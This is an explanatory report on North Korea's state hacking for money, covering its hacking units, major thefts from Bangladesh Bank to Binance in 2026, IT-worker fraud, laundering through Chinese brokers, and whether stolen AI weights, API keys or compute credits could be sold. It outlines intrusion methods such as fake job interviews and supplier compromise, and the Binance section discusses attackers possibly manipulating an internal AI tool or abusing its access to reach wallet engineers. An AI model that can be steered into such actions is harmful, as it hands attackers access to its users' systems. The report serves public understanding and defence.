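# North Korea's hacking for money, and whether stolen AI models, API keys and computing credits could be sold

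## How North Korea uses hacking to fund the state

North Korea, formally the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (DPRK), steals enough money by hacking to matter to its national income, and investigators know of no other government that does so. The hackers are state employees, most of them in a military intelligence agency. They began with banks and moved in about 2017 to cryptocurrency, digital money that is recorded on a shared public ledger (the blockchain) and can be transferred without a bank. *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, by TRM Labs, an American firm that traces cryptocurrency, covers 100 incidents since 2017. Hackers took about half of that total, some $6.36 billion, on 29 October 2026 from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Lee (2026), in *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say*, reports that this sum equals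 22 percent of North Korea's gross domestic product in 2025.

Much of what the public knows about the system comes from the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). The team, made up of the United States and ten allies, took over reporting on North Korean sanctions evasion after Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN expert panel in 2024. MSMT's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) covers January 2024 to September 2025 and draws on government intelligence, security companies and open sources. It is the fullest public account of who the hackers are and what they earn, but its contributors are governments with a policy to defend, and many of its findings rest on information from a single unnamed member state.

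### Sanctions and the turn to theft

The UN Security Council has sanctioned North Korea since its first nuclear test in 2006. The early measures dealt mainly with weapons and the people who trade in them. In 2016 and 2017, after more nuclear and missile tests, the Council extended the sanctions to the wider economy. Resolution 2371 banned exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood, and resolution 2375 added textiles and stopped new work permits for North Koreans abroad. Resolution 2397 required every member state to send home the North Koreans earning money on its territory by December 2019.

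According to the MSMT, North Korea turned to stealing cryptocurrency around 2017 because its economy was getting worse under new sanctions and the young cryptocurrency industry held fast-growing sums with weak security and little regulation. Unlike exports, theft by computer doesn't require a port or a buyer willing to break an embargo. North Korea already had capable hackers, who had disrupted South Korean broadcasters and banks in 2013 and broken into Sony Pictures in 2014.

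Sanctions only partly explain the thefts. Hackers had already taken $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in February 2016, a month before the first of the tighter resolutions. Thefts also grew when the pressure eased. In 2024 North Korea was selling arms to Russia on a large scale and, the MSMT estimates, probably earned more foreign currency than before the 2016 and 2017 sanctions. That year it also stole about 50 percent more cryptocurrency than in 2023. Need may have led the state to start stealing, but by 2024 the thefts were profitable enough to continue without it.

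### The units and their names

Most of North Korea's hacking expertise is in the Reconnaissance General Bureau (RGB), the country's main foreign intelligence agency. The MSMT's organisation chart shows hackers and computer workers across bodies that answer to the State Affairs Commission, the army and the ruling Workers' Party, with lines of command that sometimes overlap. The chain of command may be short for major operations, as one member state assesses that the country's leader, Kim Jong Un, can probably reach individual hacking units directly.

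The RGB's 3rd Bureau handles technical reconnaissance and contains at least seven hacking groups that outsiders can tell apart. Security companies call such a group an advanced persistent threat, or APT. Each company has its own naming system, so one group may have three or four names.

The units that matter most for money belong to the 110 Research Institute:

- **TraderTraitor** specialises in very large cryptocurrency thefts. Some companies track it as Jade Sleet or UNC4899.
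- **CryptoCore**, also Sapphire Sleet, steals cryptocurrency in smaller amounts.
- **Citrine Sleet**, also AppleJeus, became known for a fake cryptocurrency trading application that carried malware.
- **Temp.Hermit** is the group that the MSMT holds responsible for the Sony break-in, the Bangladesh theft and WannaCry, the 2017 malware outbreak that locked computers in more than 150 countries.

APT38 is an older label for the activity of a special team that the RGB formed in 2016 and 2017 to steal cryptocurrency, after other units had successfully attacked banks. Researchers also called this activity Bluenoroff, and later came to see two groups in it, TraderTraitor and CryptoCore.

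Andariel belongs to a different part of the RGB, Office 970. It mainly steals defence, aerospace and nuclear secrets for the weapons programmes, though it has also extorted money. American prosecutors charged one of its members in 2024 over attacks that locked the computers of five US hospitals and medical providers. Kimsuky, a group that spies on diplomats, journalists and researchers, belongs to another unit, the 63 Research Center.

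Most readers will have seen the name "Lazarus Group". The MSMT warns that people use it "widely and often imprecisely", for Andariel and Kimsuky as well as for the bank and cryptocurrency thieves. The MSMT uses it in a narrower sense, for only the four groups of the 110 Research Institute. "Bureau 121", still common in the press, is an older name used by outsiders for the RGB's entire hacking arm.

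The distinctions between the groups matter because one of them, TraderTraitor, steals most of the money. The MSMT lists 40 cryptocurrency thefts between January 2024 and September 2025, worth $2.84 billion in total. TraderTraitor carried out 14 of them and took $2.58 billion, or 91 percent. CryptoCore took about $82 million in seven thefts, and Citrine Sleet took $50 million in one. Even without the largest theft, $1.46 billion from the Bybit exchange in February 2025, TraderTraitor's share would be about four fifths. What North Korea steals next therefore depends largely on what suits TraderTraitor.

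### What theft brings in

Governments and tracing firms count the thefts separately, and no single series runs to the end of 2026. The table therefore combines the MSMT's figures with a 2025 total from Chainalysis, another American blockchain analysis firm, and with TRM Labs' count for 2026.

| Period | Cryptocurrency stolen | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1.19 billion | MSMT |
| January to September 2025 | $1.65 billion | MSMT |
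| All of 2025 | over $2 billion | Chainalysis |
| 2026, to 30 October | $7.4 billion, including $6.36 billion from Binance | TRM Labs |

The MSMT's figures are a minimum, since they include only thefts that its members attribute to North Korea with high certainty. Commercial firms use different criteria. Chainalysis counts $13.24 billion stolen since 2021, according to the Korean-language article *전 세계 코인 해킹 피해 89%가 북한 연관…5년간 18조원 탈취 추정* (이, 2026). That is more than TRM Labs finds for a period four years longer. Whichever count is used, the thefts have grown substantially. In December 2022, South Korea's spy agency put five years of such thefts at about $1.1 billion, less than the hackers took in 2024.

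Five thefts account for $9.1 billion of TRM Labs' $12.8 billion total. Without the Binance theft, the figure for the first ten months of 2026 would be about $1 billion, no more than in an ordinary recent year. The state's income from theft is irregular, with long stretches of small thefts and an occasional enormous one, so planners in Pyongyang cannot budget for the next large one.

Every figure in the table also gives the value of the stolen cryptocurrency at the time of the theft, not the amount North Korea can spend. Part of what was stolen from Binance was in stablecoins, tokens tied to the dollar whose issuers can freeze them. TRM Labs reports that these issuers and the security council of Arbitrum, one of the affected blockchains, froze nearly $2.7 billion. It is not yet known how much of the rest the state will ever spend.

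### Theft beside the state's other income

The MSMT estimates that cryptocurrency theft supplied about a third of North Korea's foreign currency revenue in 2024. A UN expert panel had earlier put the share at about half. The share fell even though the thefts grew, because arms sales and other business with Russia grew faster.

The MSMT says only that those arms sales were worth "billions of U.S. dollars". If the $1.19 billion stolen in 2024 was a third of what North Korea earned abroad that year, the total was about $3.6 billion. Subtracting the theft and the lowest estimate for computer workers' wages, $350 million, leaves about $2 billion for arms, other labour abroad and ordinary trade combined. So either the arms sales brought in less than the MSMT's phrase suggests, at least in foreign currency, or "a third" is a loose figure. By the same rough estimate, the face value of the Binance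 theft is about 1.75 times everything North Korea earned abroad in 2024.

North Korea also earns money from manual labour abroad. MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) puts the state's earnings from overseas workers at $450 million to $800 million in 2025. It estimates that 35,600 to 101,280 of them work in at least 17 countries, mostly in China. This estimate is separate from the similar range for computer workers, which covers a different year and a far smaller workforce.

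How North Korea spends the money is harder to establish than how it gets it. The MSMT links the money to nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles, and the agencies that run the hackers and computer workers include those in charge of both programmes. These agencies also spend such earnings on domestic construction and consumer goods, which frees other money for weapons.

### The IT workers

Besides hacking, North Korea raises money by having IT workers take remote jobs with foreign companies under false identities and pass most of their pay to the state. *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker Threat*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, traces the practice back to about 2017. The spread of remote work during the Covid-19 pandemic made it much easier. Accomplices have stood in for the workers at video interviews, and some in the United States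 run "laptop farms", where they keep the computers that employers send out so that workers in China or Pyongyang can operate them remotely and appear to be in the United States. As American prosecutors stepped up their pursuit of the scheme in 2024, some of the workers turned to employers in Europe.

Each worker has a quota, usually at least $10,000 a month, and may keep as little as 5 to 10 percent of what they earn. The MSMT puts the scheme's income in 2024 at $350 million to $800 million, slightly less than in 2023. It also counts 1,000 to 2,000 workers abroad and 450 to 1,200 inside North Korea, with average earnings of about $10,000 a month. Those figures imply a total of roughly $175 million to $385 million a year, which overlaps only the bottom of the MSMT's income range. The headcount is deliberately cautious, and a 2023 UN estimate went as high as 10,000 workers, so the higher income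 is possible. But an income of $800 million would require many more workers, or much higher earnings per worker, than the MSMT can confirm.

Some of these workers also steal. They committed ten of the 40 thefts on the MSMT's list, though these come to only about $23 million. Since late 2024, dismissed workers have also threatened more often to publish a former employer's source code or give it to a competitor. 38 North, a research group that specialises in North Korea, argues in *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* that the MSMT treats the workers too much as a branch of the hacking force. It cites the 2024 theft of $62.5 million from Munchables, an online game, probably by IT workers who knew how to exploit the game's code but then struggled to move the money. The objection is fair, because a programmer employed at a technology company has access that TraderTraitor would have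 to work hard to get, but lacks TraderTraitor's skill at getting away with the proceeds.

The scheme continues despite years of countermeasures. On 28 October 2026, the day before the Binance theft, the US Treasury sanctioned eight North Koreans and two Russians for their part in the scheme (Sokolin, 2026, *US sanctions 10 North Korean and Russian nationals*).

### How investigators attribute a theft

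No one claims responsibility for these thefts, so investigators infer who was behind them from the malware, servers and ways of approaching victims that hackers reuse. Citrine Sleet, for example, left the word "Jeus" in its code. Governments also draw on intelligence that they rarely publish, and they sometimes bring criminal charges. In 2018 American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, over the Sony and WannaCry attacks.

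Cryptocurrency provides further evidence because anyone can read the ledger. Analysts record the addresses that received money from earlier thefts and watch where newly stolen money goes. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) named TraderTraitor within a day, based on blockchain movements in the hours after the theft. One clue, according to the Korean report by 이, was that money from Binance mixed with money that had left another exchange, Bitget, the month before.

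Mixing of this sort is good evidence that the same people controlled both sums at that moment, but weaker evidence about who broke in. North Korean hackers hand some of their laundering to outside intermediaries, who can have more than one client, so the strongest attributions combine blockchain records with other evidence. TRM Labs said it had evidence from both on and off the blockchain, according to Reuters' *Blockchain analysis firm TRM says N. Korea behind $6.3 bil. Binance crypto theft* (2026). The FBI named TraderTraitor on 31 October, two days after the theft, according to CNA's *North Korea slams FBI allegations over Binance hack as 'grave' provocation* (2026).

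The three bodies agree, but their counts are not entirely independent. Both firms read the same ledger, and Chainalysis also helped to produce the MSMT's totals. An error in the shared record of which addresses belong to North Korea could therefore affect more than one count. The risk is smallest for the largest thefts, which intelligence agencies and several companies investigate at once. It is greater for smaller thefts. The MSMT blames North Korea for eight of the 40 thefts, worth about $100 million, without being able to say which group was responsible.

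North Korea denies nearly all of the hacking attributed to it. Kim Yo Jong, the leader's sister and a senior party official, called the FBI's statement on Binance "a trite provocation" (Kim and Kim, 2026, *North Korea denies involvement in Binance hack and criticizes FBI probe*). In Xinhua's version of her statement, *Senior DPRK official slams U.S. for defamation over Binance heist* (2026), she accused Washington of trying to paint her country as a "cyber criminal state". In the passages the two agencies quote, she attacks American motives but does not address the blockchain evidence. Pyongyang treats the MSMT in the same way, and in September 2026 dismissed it as a US-backed "ghost group" (Hou, 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*). The MSMT does lack the UN's authority and has no Chinese or Russian member, but this does not show that its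 findings are wrong.

### Weights, API keys and compute credits

Like cryptocurrency exchanges, AI developers and their customers hold valuable assets that exist only as data or account entries. AI models, API keys and computing credits could tempt the North Korean hackers who steal from those exchanges.

An AI model consists mainly of **weights**, a very long list of numbers that the developer sets by training the model on large amounts of data. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The weights are stored as files, and a trillion weights at two bytes each take up about two terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. Anyone with the files and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's permission. A thief who copies the files leaves the originals in place, so the owner may not notice the theft and cannot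 recall the copy. Most developers of frontier models keep their weights secret and sell only access to the model, but developers of open-weight models let anyone download theirs.

An **API key** is a secret string of characters that gives a customer's software access to a paid AI service. (An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which one program sends requests to another.) The model stays on the provider's computers, and the provider bills the key's owner for every request, whoever sends it. A stolen key therefore loses its value once it reaches a spending limit, or once the owner or provider notices the theft and cancels the key.

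**Compute credits** are balances that pay for computing or AI use on a cloud provider's machines. Customers buy them in advance, and cloud companies also grant them to start-ups and researchers to win their business. The credits are entries in the provider's own books, normally tied to one account and often with an expiry date, and the provider can cancel them at will. Nobody can cancel bitcoin, and a thief who holds it can look up its price at any time.

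## The largest thefts, from Bangladesh Bank to Binance

North Korea's hackers have taken their largest sums by getting a payment system to approve transfers its owners did not want. Four thefts between 2016 and 2026 followed this pattern, and the victims were a central bank, the payment system of an online game and two cryptocurrency exchanges. In each case the hackers tricked an employee of the victim or its supplier, used that person's computer to reach the systems that authorise payments, and sent the money to themselves without having to break the encryption that protected it.

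Much of what the public knows about the three cryptocurrency thefts comes from the victims. A company that has just lost its customers' money has an incentive to describe the thieves as exceptionally skilled, and its account may change as its investigators learn more. The Bangladesh case is easier to check because it led to criminal charges, lawsuits and hearings in the Philippine Senate.

### Bangladesh Bank, 2016

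Bangladesh's central bank kept part of its foreign reserves in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. To spend from the account, it sent orders over SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. An order with the right credentials looked genuine in New York, so anyone who controlled the bank's SWIFT terminal could spend the money in the account.

According to the American criminal complaint against Park Jin Hyok, the programmer charged in 2018, the hackers got into Bangladesh Bank by posing as a job applicant. In early 2015 they sent its employees a link to a supposed CV, and at least one fell for it. In May 2015 accomplices opened dollar accounts under false names at a Manila branch of Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC), a Philippine bank, and left them untouched for almost nine months. By January 2016 the hackers had malware on Bangladesh Bank's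 network that showed them how its staff made international payments.

The hackers sent their transfer orders on the night of Thursday 4 February 2016. The weekend begins on Friday in Bangladesh and on Saturday in the United States, and the following Monday was Chinese New Year, a holiday in the Philippines. The hackers had also disabled the printer that gave the bank's staff a paper record of each transfer. On the Monday, Bangladesh Bank asked RCBC to stop the payments, but RCBC received the message a day late. By then the branch had paid out about $58 million.

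The 35 orders totaled $951 million. The New York Fed carried out five of them, worth $101 million, and held the other 30 for review, partly by luck. The RCBC branch was on Jupiter Street, and "Jupiter" was also the name of a ship under American sanctions against Iran, which helped trigger the screening. Deutsche Bank, which was handling a $20 million transfer to a supposed charity in Sri Lanka, noticed that the order misspelled "foundation", and Bangladesh recovered all $20 million.

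The remaining $81 million reached Manila, where much of it went through casinos, which Philippine law did not yet require to report suspicious transactions. Bangladesh has recovered about $15 million of it, mostly from a man who organised gambling trips. The thieves and their helpers therefore kept about $66 million, which is 7 percent of what they tried to steal and 65 percent of the $101 million that left New York.

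The difference between those two percentages explains much of what North Korea did next. The hackers completely defeated the controls at Bangladesh Bank but lost most of the money because it had to pass through other banks, whose staff and software could stop it. They also needed accounts at a bank branch, so they depended on people the police could find. A Philippine court convicted the branch's manager, Maia Santos Deguito, of money laundering in 2019.

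It is less clear whether anyone inside Bangladesh Bank helped. FBI agents reportedly found evidence against at least one employee. The emails in the complaint can explain the intrusion without an insider, but they don't rule one out.

### The Ronin bridge, 2022

Axie Infinity is an online game in which players buy, breed and trade digital creatures. Its developer, the Vietnamese company Sky Mavis, built a separate blockchain for it called Ronin. Players moved money in and out of Ronin through a "bridge", a service that holds deposits on one blockchain and issues matching tokens on another. Popular bridges accumulate large deposits, and by early 2022 Ronin's held more than half a billion dollars.

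Nine computers called validators, each with its own secret key, controlled withdrawals from the pool. A withdrawal needed signatures from five of them, so a thief with only four keys could take nothing. But Sky Mavis ran four of the nine. In November 2021 the Axie DAO, an organisation set up to govern the game's community funds, also allowed Sky Mavis to sign on behalf of its validator, to help with a surge in traffic. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. Anyone who got far enough into Sky Mavis's systems could therefore collect all five signatures.

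Sky Mavis said the hackers had compromised one employee, who had since left the company, through spear-phishing, which uses messages written for a particular victim. The Block, a cryptocurrency news outlet, later reported more detail from two unnamed people, who said a senior engineer went through several rounds of interviews with a company that didn't exist, received a very generous offer and opened the document containing it, which carried spyware. Sky Mavis did not mention a job offer, but the two accounts are compatible. American agencies warned in April 2022 that North Korean hackers were sending offers of well-paid jobs to employees of cryptocurrency companies, which makes The Block's account more likely.

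On 23 March 2022 the hackers withdrew 173,600 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and 25.5 million units of a stablecoin, together worth about $540 million that day. Sky Mavis had no system to watch for large withdrawals and discovered the theft only on 29 March, after a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether. By then the price of ether had risen, bringing the loss to about $620 million. The FBI used that figure when it attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group and APT38 on 14 April.

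American authorities later seized about $30 million of the $620 million, and the Norwegian police and Binance each recovered about $6 million. The thieves kept about 93 percent of what they stole, compared with 7 percent of what they had tried to take in Bangladesh. Sky Mavis repaid its players, partly with a $150 million investment led by Binance.

### Bybit, 2025

Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, kept much of its customers' ether in a cold wallet, whose keys are stored on offline devices. Several executives had to approve any transfer out of it, each on a separate device, so that hackers could not empty the wallet by tricking a single employee.

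The hackers instead went after Safe{Wallet}, whose software Bybit's executives used to view and approve transactions. Safe's investigators traced the theft to 4 February 2025, when the hackers took over a Safe developer's computer and gained the developer's access to the company's cloud account. On 19 February they changed the code of Safe's web page so that it would work normally for every customer except Bybit.

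Two days later Bybit's executives, including its chief executive, Ben Zhou, unknowingly signed over control of the cold wallet while their screens showed a routine transfer between two of the company's own wallets. Their signing devices displayed the real instruction, but in a form that few people can read. The hackers emptied the wallet and restored the original web page within minutes. Investigators found copies of the altered code in the executives' browsers and in a public web archive.

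As with Ronin, the weakness was that several approvals depended on a single company. Ronin needed five signatures, and Sky Mavis could supply all of them. Bybit's signers were separate people with separate devices, but they all relied on the same web page to see what they were signing.

Published values for the Bybit theft vary a little with the ether price used. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) gives $1.4 billion, while *North Korean Hackers ‘Industrialized’ Crypto Theft* (Modern Consensus) gives $1.5 billion, a figure from the security firm CertiK. Zhou said in April 2025 that about 4 percent of the money was frozen. Bybit replaced the missing ether with loans and purchases, so its customers lost nothing and the exchange survived. The FBI named TraderTraitor as the thief within a week.

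### Binance, 2026

Binance changed its account of the October 2026 theft as it investigated. In its *Security Incident Update*, published within hours, it suspected that a single laptop had been breached, belonging to an engineer who deployed and maintained its software. By 31 October it had found "additional points of breach". Its chief executive, Richard Teng, said that the attackers had destroyed their tools and traces as they went, according to Greig. In its full incident report, published on 3 November, Binance described an attack involving three engineers. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes the report at length and, like Binance, calls them Engineers A, B and C.

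Engineer A worked on the team that runs Binance's wallets. In June he clicked on a search engine advertisement and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program developers use to install other software on Apple computers. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed his passwords and other credentials, but the hackers had already learned what his job was and who his colleagues were.

Engineer B was looking for a new job. In September someone who claimed to be a project director wrote to him on a genuine recruitment site, where his profile showed that he worked at Binance. A supposed human resources manager interviewed him and shared a social media account with personal photos and videos to win his trust. Binance said this was more advanced than the deceptions it had seen before. The "chief executive" of the fake company then interviewed him. *Binance says a fake job interview led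 to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes a video call, but *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) says this interview took place over text. Near the end the interviewer asked Engineer B to download a coding assignment, and he did so on his work computer. The assignment contained malware that Binance's security software failed to recognise.

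For the next few weeks the hackers had control of a computer inside Binance but, as far as is known, no access to its wallets. On 20 October they used Engineer B's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the machines of Engineer A and of Engineer C, another wallet developer. Engineer A's machine held a digital pass that let its holder run new software on Binance's servers. On the afternoon of 29 October the hackers logged on to Engineer C's computer and used the pass to start their own program, which they used to get Binance's wallet-signing service to approve their withdrawals.

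Binance said in its first statement that it had found no sign of stolen private keys, the secret numbers that control a wallet. The hackers apparently didn't need the keys, since Binance's own service signed the transactions for them. In this respect, the theft was more like the one at Bangladesh Bank than the one at Ronin, where the hackers obtained the validators' keys.

The first transfers began at 20:05 UTC. In four minutes the hackers took 233.46 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, from five "hot" wallets, which stay connected to the internet so that customers can withdraw quickly. They also took large amounts of two other currencies. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) puts these early transfers at almost $400 million. Binance's staff received an alert and began to investigate, but the hackers then took $1.4 billion in bitcoin. They also used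 about 50 more signed transactions, and the total reached $6.34 billion. The last transfer was at 23:56, three hours and 51 minutes after the first, according to Reuters' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026).

More than nine tenths of the money left after the first wave of transfers, so the slow response may have cost Binance more than the break-in itself. If its staff had been able to stop the later transfers, the loss would have been about the size of the $387 million theft Bitget reported that autumn. Binance suspended withdrawals, but this did not cancel the authorisations the hackers had already obtained. It had no procedure for revoking them and had to devise one during the attack.

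By 3 November, companies and blockchain operators had frozen about $2.85 billion, or 45 percent of the total. That left about $3.5 billion out of reach, more than twice the amount stolen from Bybit. Binance promised to cover every customer's loss from its emergency fund, SAFU, and its own money, and reopened for deposits and withdrawals on 1 November. *Binance Repays Users After $6.3B Hack, but SAFU Is Half Full* (Brooks, 2026) reported on 3 December that Binance had reimbursed its users and that the fund held about $500 million. A fund twice that size would cover less than a sixth of a loss as large as October's.

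Binance has also hired a security company to check its findings. The reported order of events is unlikely to change much, because the final transfers are on public ledgers and several employees' computers were available to examine. Events between September and 20 October are less certain, because the hackers were removing their traces during those weeks.

### How much the AI tool mattered

Two AI tools come into the Binance story, and some of the coverage has confused them. In June, Engineer A downloaded the tampered copy of Homebrew while trying to install a popular AI coding tool. The malware was in Homebrew, and the AI tool was only his reason for looking for it. Landymore blames the theft on "vibe coding", the practice of letting AI write software from instructions in ordinary language, because Engineer A wanted the AI tool. But an advertisement for any other program that developers want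 could have worked as well. Binance also detected the June infection, and the hackers needed another way in three months later.

Only a limited number of engineers had direct access to Binance's wallets, a person familiar with the theft told Reuters. On 20 October the hackers used Binance's own AI tool to get from an engineer who apparently had no such access to two who worked on the wallets. Ori Segal, a security executive interviewed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, thinks the only new element in the theft was that the victim had AI, and that the other steps didn't need it.

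Others have put more weight on the attackers' use of AI. "AI is just making hacking so much easier now," Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, told Yahoo Finance. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) presents the remark as blaming AI for the breach. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, predicted the day before the incident report came out that AI would soon "turbocharge" such thefts. Both may be right about hacking in general, but there is little evidence that AI made this theft easier. Landymore suggests that the interviewer's photos and videos could have been AI fabrications, but says this is a guess. Tom Robinson, of the blockchain analysis firm Elliptic, thought even the rapid movement of the money afterwards looked like ordinary automation under human supervision, not the work of an AI agent.

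This absence of evidence does not prove much, because a hacker who uses a chatbot to write malware or polish a recruiter's messages leaves no sign of it on the victim's computers. Investigators would have to find the evidence in the AI company's records or on the hackers' machines.

It is also unclear what the hackers did with Binance's tool. They may have manipulated the AI model into taking a harmful action, or they may simply have used permissions that the tool already had on other employees' computers. Defending against the first requires a model that is harder to manipulate, while defending against the second requires ordinary limits on what internal software can reach. Binance later rebuilt both the tool and the controls on who and what could access it, which fits the second explanation somewhat better, though a careful company would probably do both in either case.

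If permissions were the problem, an older remote administration program with the same access would have worked just as well for the hackers. The Bangladesh Bank hackers moved between computers without any AI, and nothing in the public accounts of the Bybit theft suggests that the hackers needed it there. The Binance hackers had five months' knowledge of the wallet team and a working foothold, so they might well have found another route without the AI tool, though perhaps a slower or more visible one. The tool was essential to the theft as it happened, but the hackers could probably have carried out a similar theft without it. The more lasting concern is that companies are now giving such tools access to many employees' computers at once, which creates more routes like the one the hackers found.

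### Job offers and suppliers as ways in

Fake recruitment was a known North Korean method long before September 2026, and Binance was expecting it. The company says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean attempts in 2026 alone. According to Greig, the attempts included fake interviews, malware disguised as developer tools, altered browser extensions and malicious video-conferencing software. Michael Barnhart, who tracks North Korean hackers at the security firm DTEX, told Reuters that Binance was "just getting barraged".

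The method is hard to stop for several reasons. Programmers expect a coding test when they apply for a job, so a request to download and run a stranger's code does not look odd. Professional networking sites show where people work and often what they work on. People secretly looking for another job have a reason not to ask their employer's security team whether a recruiter is genuine. Tyler Reguly, of the security company Fortra, told Muncaster that employers should expect people to attend interviews on company time, and should control what a work laptop can download and run. He conceded that developers' laptops are among the hardest to lock down without disrupting their work.

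Hackers can get around a well-defended target's security by breaking into one of its suppliers. Before Bybit, TraderTraitor did this to DMM Bitcoin, a Japanese exchange that lost $308 million in May 2024. The FBI and the Japanese police found that a hacker posing as a recruiter had contacted an employee of Ginco, the company that supplied DMM's wallet software, and sent a "pre-employment test" containing malicious code. About two months later the hackers used the employee's access, probably to alter a genuine transfer request from DMM, so DMM's own staff need not have made any mistake.

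Hackers may also find a supplier's developer easier to deceive than an executive at an exchange. Exchange executives know that they are targets, but a programmer at a small software company may never have thought about being one, even if the company's customers hold billions of dollars. Hackers can also invent a whole business. Greig writes that the theft of $290 million from Drift, a cryptocurrency trading platform, earlier in 2026 involved fake companies.

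### From banks to cryptocurrency

The table compares how long each theft took and how much the thieves kept. The time runs from the first known approach or intrusion, so preparation may have started earlier.

| Theft | Time to the theft | Sum that left | Recovered or frozen | Share still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh Bank, 2016 | about a year | $101 million | $35 million | 65% |
| Ronin, 2022 | unknown | $620 million | about $42 million | about 93% |
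| Bybit, 2025 | 17 days | $1.46 billion | about 4% | about 96% |
| Binance, 2026 | about five months | $6.34 billion | $2.85 billion | 55% |

The biggest advantage of cryptocurrency for the thieves, which the last column leaves out, is that no outside bank has to pass the payment on. At Bangladesh Bank, other institutions held back $850 million of the $951 million before it went anywhere. In the other three thefts, the money arrived once the victim's system had approved the transfer, so it could be frozen only afterwards. How much investigators could freeze depended largely on what the hackers had taken. Ether has no issuer who can block it, unlike the stablecoins taken from Binance.

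Outside the Binance case, the evidence that the hackers are patient is mixed. They waited about a year in Bangladesh, but stole from Bybit less than three weeks after the first known intrusion at Safe. They seem to act as soon as they have what they need. At Binance they spent the time getting from one engineer to another until they reached someone whose access let them move money.

North Korean thefts in general have not become larger either. Greig reports that Chainalysis calculated a rise in the average reported loss per attack from $50 million in 2021 to $185 million in 2026. If this average refers to North Korean thefts, TRM Labs' total of $7.4 billion for 2026 would mean about 40 thefts. Without Binance, the other 39 would average less than $30 million, below the 2021 figure. This is only a rough check because the two firms count differently, but it suggests that the Binance theft accounts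 for the whole increase. Even before that theft, according to Modern Consensus, CertiK had noticed fewer attacks and a greater focus on the most valuable targets.

AI companies have the same kinds of weak points as these victims. Their engineers look for new jobs, install tools from the internet and rely on outside suppliers, and some engineers have access to model weights or large computing accounts. The four thefts give no reason to think that hackers who got into Binance and Safe couldn't get into an AI company. But a thief who copied a model's weights would still have to find a buyer.

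## How stolen assets become spendable money

North Korea also has to find buyers for its stolen cryptocurrency, because most of its suppliers want ordinary currency. The buyers pay in yuan or dollars, a step investigators call cash-out. North Korea loses part of the stolen money at this step, and in one case the thieves gave up almost all of it.

### The laundering process

The MSMT finds the same few operations in most thefts, though the steps vary. The launderers swap whatever the hackers took for widely traded currencies, mainly ether and bitcoin, which no issuer can freeze. They mix the coins with other people's so that an observer cannot easily match deposits to withdrawals. They also move the value between blockchains, so an analyst has to find the trail again on a different ledger. Between these steps the money may sit for a while, usually as bitcoin. Finally, the launderers change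 it into USDT, a dollar stablecoin issued by Tether, and send that to an over-the-counter (OTC) broker, a private dealer who pays out ordinary currency.

The thieves convert the stolen funds into a stablecoin just before selling them, which makes the funds once again easy to freeze.

These steps leave the transactions visible on the public ledger, but they give the thieves time, because exchanges and issuers can block only addresses that someone has already identified. Greig reports that Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions through 12,000 wallets on 11 blockchains in the first days after the Binance theft, with money reaching a new wallet every 25 seconds. A wallet could pass an exchange's check and receive stolen money a few hours later.

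The MSMT notes that cryptocurrency services often have little that slows a transfer down. Banks have more time to stop a payment, as the Bangladesh Bank hackers found.

### Brokers and their cut

Most of the brokers are in China. The US Treasury sanctioned one of them, Wu Huihui, in 2023. He helped a North Korean hacker sell more than $2.6 million in bitcoin. In 2019 he also changed millions of dollars' worth of cryptocurrency into yuan and paid it into bank accounts that North Koreans controlled. The MSMT says this is the usual arrangement. North Koreans receive the money on cards from UnionPay, China's main card network. The cards are linked to accounts in the names of Chinese citizens, so the accounts look ordinary to the bank. North Korea has used at least 15 Chinese banks, including the country's largest, to launder money from hacking or IT work.

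A few of these helpers do more than change money. According to the MSMT, two employees of a Shenzhen technology company obtained forged identity documents for the hackers and helped plan thefts between 2020 and 2022. Members of the MSMT have given Beijing names, photographs and account numbers several times since 2023. They say China never indicated that it had acted on this information.

The broker keeps a share of the cryptocurrency as payment, but the MSMT does not say how much, which leaves a serious gap in any estimate of North Korea's income. Every ten percentage points of commission on the roughly $3.5 billion in unfrozen funds from Binance would cost the state $350 million, as much as the MSMT's lowest estimate of what all North Korean IT workers earned in 2024.

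Investigators also disagree about who bears the risk that the money is frozen during laundering. Michael Barnhart of DTEX told Greig that TraderTraitor passes stolen funds to Chinese launderers immediately, for a lump sum or a percentage, and that the launderers bear the loss if the funds are later frozen. In his view, Chinese criminals make the blockchain transfers that people attribute to North Korea. The MSMT, however, says that the hackers often launder the money themselves and "likely outsourced some" of the work after the Bybit theft. Pierce Vaughn, an investigator at Chainalysis, likewise described the automation after the Binance theft as TraderTraitor's own.

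If Barnhart is right and the launderers paid a lump sum, North Korea may have had its money from Binance within days, and freezes by investigators since then have not reduced it. Launderers who lose money to freezes will presumably offer less next time, so freezes would still hurt North Korea, but later. If the launderers instead pay a percentage of what they sell, North Korea has to wait for its money and shares their losses.

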